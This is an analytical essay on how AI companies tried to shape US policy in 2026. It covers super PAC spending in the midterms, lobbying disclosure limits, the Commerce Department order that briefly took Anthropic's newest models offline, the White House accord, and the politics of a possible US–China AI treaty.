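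OpenAI's staff disagree about how strict AI rules should be. While the company's president was funding Leading the Future, some employees backed Guardrails Alliance, a new committee that supports stricter rules.

According to Stan (2026), *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Leading the Future mainly wanted to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who promoted them. The network used China as one of its arguments, saying at its launch in August 2025 that it would oppose policies that helped China gain the lead in AI. It made much the same argument against New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

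Anthropic's side favoured keeping chips from China. When the company announced a $20 million donation to Public First in February 2026, it listed export controls on chips among the policies the group would support to keep America ahead of authoritarian rivals. The other network cited China as a reason for fewer rules at home. A candidate could therefore have taken money from either network without hearing an argument for détente.

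Neither network seems to have expected China to sway many voters, though. They evidently use the threat from China mainly to persuade policymakers in Washington. In the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. Some of its advertisements linked him to deportations by attacking him for working at Palantir, which supplies software to the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's early donors.

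Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat still went to a supporter of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis in The Intercept.

### What the money achieved in November

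Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network started with about $100 million and ended with just over $20 million. In October, Sam Altman had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

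Most of the network's general election money went to safe seats. The Intercept found that by late October only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributed a change of tactics to a backlash from both parties. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog complained that this broke disclosure rules.

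Money spent on safe seats makes a group's record look better than it is. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose methods Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted that its candidates won about 92 percent of their races. They won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

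Such groups can still have influence if politicians fear them. Fairshake took credit for unseating Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and a threat to do the same to others may have changed some votes at no cost to the group. But Brown won in 2026 even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, so members of Congress who were worried about AI money now have less reason to be.

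The groups that favour regulation had mixed results. The news site Transformer thought they did well, but most Republicans backed by either AI network lost in the closest races Fortune tallied. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so it is difficult to credit or blame any group. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that opposition to data centres helped to decide important races. People who voted against a data centre may have been thinking about electricity bills, and may have had no opinion about talks with Beijing.

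### Lobbying over an agreement with China

Lobbyists in Washington must file quarterly reports on who pays them, roughly how much, which subjects they work on and which parts of the government they contact. They do not have to say what they asked for, so a report that listed AI talks with China would not show whether the company supported or opposed them. The Tech Transparency Project found that Palantir's reports mostly concerned defence and other spending bills, along with subjects such as AI regulation, but it published this in February 2025, long before the talks resumed.

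The rules also leave out a lot of influence. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying for a client generally do not have to register, so a chief executive can phone the president without being listed as a lobbyist in any report. A member of the Defense Policy Board can give the defence secretary the same advice officially. A lack of filings on the China talks would therefore be weak evidence that firms had not tried to influence them.

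Executives' public statements are easier to interpret. Altman asked the Security Council for secure channels to share information about incidents, and Amodei welcomed the hotline. Huang and Zuckerberg attacked an industry-wide slowdown, but that would be a domestic arrangement, and someone could oppose it and still want the two governments to talk. The industry's fiercest public arguments in 2026 were about regulation at home and chips. An incident channel threatens neither, which may be why it was easier to agree on.

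### The order that took Anthropic's models off the market

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. That evening it announced that it had switched both models off for everyone, less than a week after Fable 5's general release.

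Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding" and said the government had not specified its security concerns, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process for doing so. Anthropic had campaigned for years to restrict other companies' chip exports before the government restricted exports of its models.

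The order came ten days after Trump signed the voluntary testing policy that Sacks had helped to soften. Sacks's changes evidently did not stop the administration from acting much more strictly by other means. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). At its April sales rate, Anthropic would have taken in about $1.5 billion over those eighteen days, but it probably lost only a small part of that because customers could still use its older models.

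This is strong evidence that a rich and well-connected company cannot always protect even its main product, but weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and its competitors had no reason to defend it because they could take its customers. A company on better terms with the White House might have received a call first.

The government used the order to take a leading model off the market within hours and without a new law, so it could probably make American companies follow an agreement with China about which models they may release. An agreement about training would be harder to enforce this way, because the order concerned access to models that Anthropic had already finished.

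### The White House accord

The companies did better in September. On the 29th, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that these include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is legally voluntary.

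Amodei had asked for outside evaluators and got only a promise of them. He did not get a law or a limit on the pace of development, and he told reporters the accord was only "a start". Huang and Zuckerberg wanted each company to decide for itself how fast to go, and they gave up almost nothing. Sacks was delighted and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord was light, which is what one would expect if Nvidia, Meta and the investors had the most influence, but also if nobody had lobbied Trump. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and less than a week earlier Trump had told the public that the Justice Department was enough of a guardrail. We can't tell from the accord which explanation is right, because the president and most of the signatories wanted the same thing. It may also have been light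 because six companies that disagreed about safety all had to sign it.

A voluntary accord can become more demanding. According to Reuters, the White House said in early December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls were to follow in January.

### Whether the firms lead or follow

The strongest evidence of corporate influence comes from Pentagon purchasing. People in Silicon Valley had asked for years for more use of Other Transaction agreements. Eric Schmidt praised them to Congress in 2018 and recommended them the next year as chairman of the Defense Innovation Board. Shyam Sankar of Palantir told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with them, and Andreessen Horowitz promoted them in 2025. That year Pete Hegseth made them a preferred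 way to buy software. He also abolished the system for setting weapons requirements, which start-ups blamed for long delays.

Even here, some of the push came from inside the government. According to the Bulletin, an Army purchasing official named Lauren Dailey worked out how to use these agreements for start-ups after reading a short amendment in a defence act. Many Pentagon reformers already wanted what the firms were asking for, and the firms probably made it happen sooner and on a larger scale.

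Firms have had less success when the public paid attention. Large technology companies and investors wanted Congress to ban states from regulating AI, and Trump supported them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove such a ban from a budget bill. That December, New York's governor signed a state AI law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

On China, governments have mostly acted first. Huang's lobbying helped get the H200 licences, but Beijing rejected most of the chips and Washington later closed the route through foreign data centres. The Treasury had proposed an incident channel before Altman and Amodei spoke at the Security Council. No company could have arranged or prevented the Trump–Xi summits.

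Companies also change to suit whoever is in power. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, backed Kamala Harris in 2024, then said after Trump's victory that the new administration had a "massive mandate". Palantir hired a lobbying firm connected to Trump, and it already employed a senior Pentagon official from the Obama years. A company that can work with either party probably expects to adapt to policy more often than make it. Democrats are about to control Congress, so the AI companies will have to adapt again.

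AI firms and their advisers would have more power over a treaty than over an incident channel, because blocking a treaty is much easier than getting one passed. Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists followed 98 policy disputes in Washington for a 2009 book and found that the side with more money often lost and that existing policy usually survived. While an incident channel does not need a vote in Congress, a treaty setting verified limits would need two-thirds of the Senate, so opponents would need to persuade only 34 senators to block it.

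Past treaties show that an industry can use this power for or against an agreement. In 1997 the Senate voted 74 to 26 to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows international inspectors into private factories. The main association of American chemical manufacturers supported it, partly because its members would have faced trade restrictions if the United States had stayed out. Two years later the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests. The directors of the American weapons laboratories had testified that they could not be certain of keeping the country's warheads reliable without testing, and opponents used this testimony effectively against the treaty. If a president sent the Senate a treaty on AI, senators would ask the frontier labs and the drone makers similar questions.
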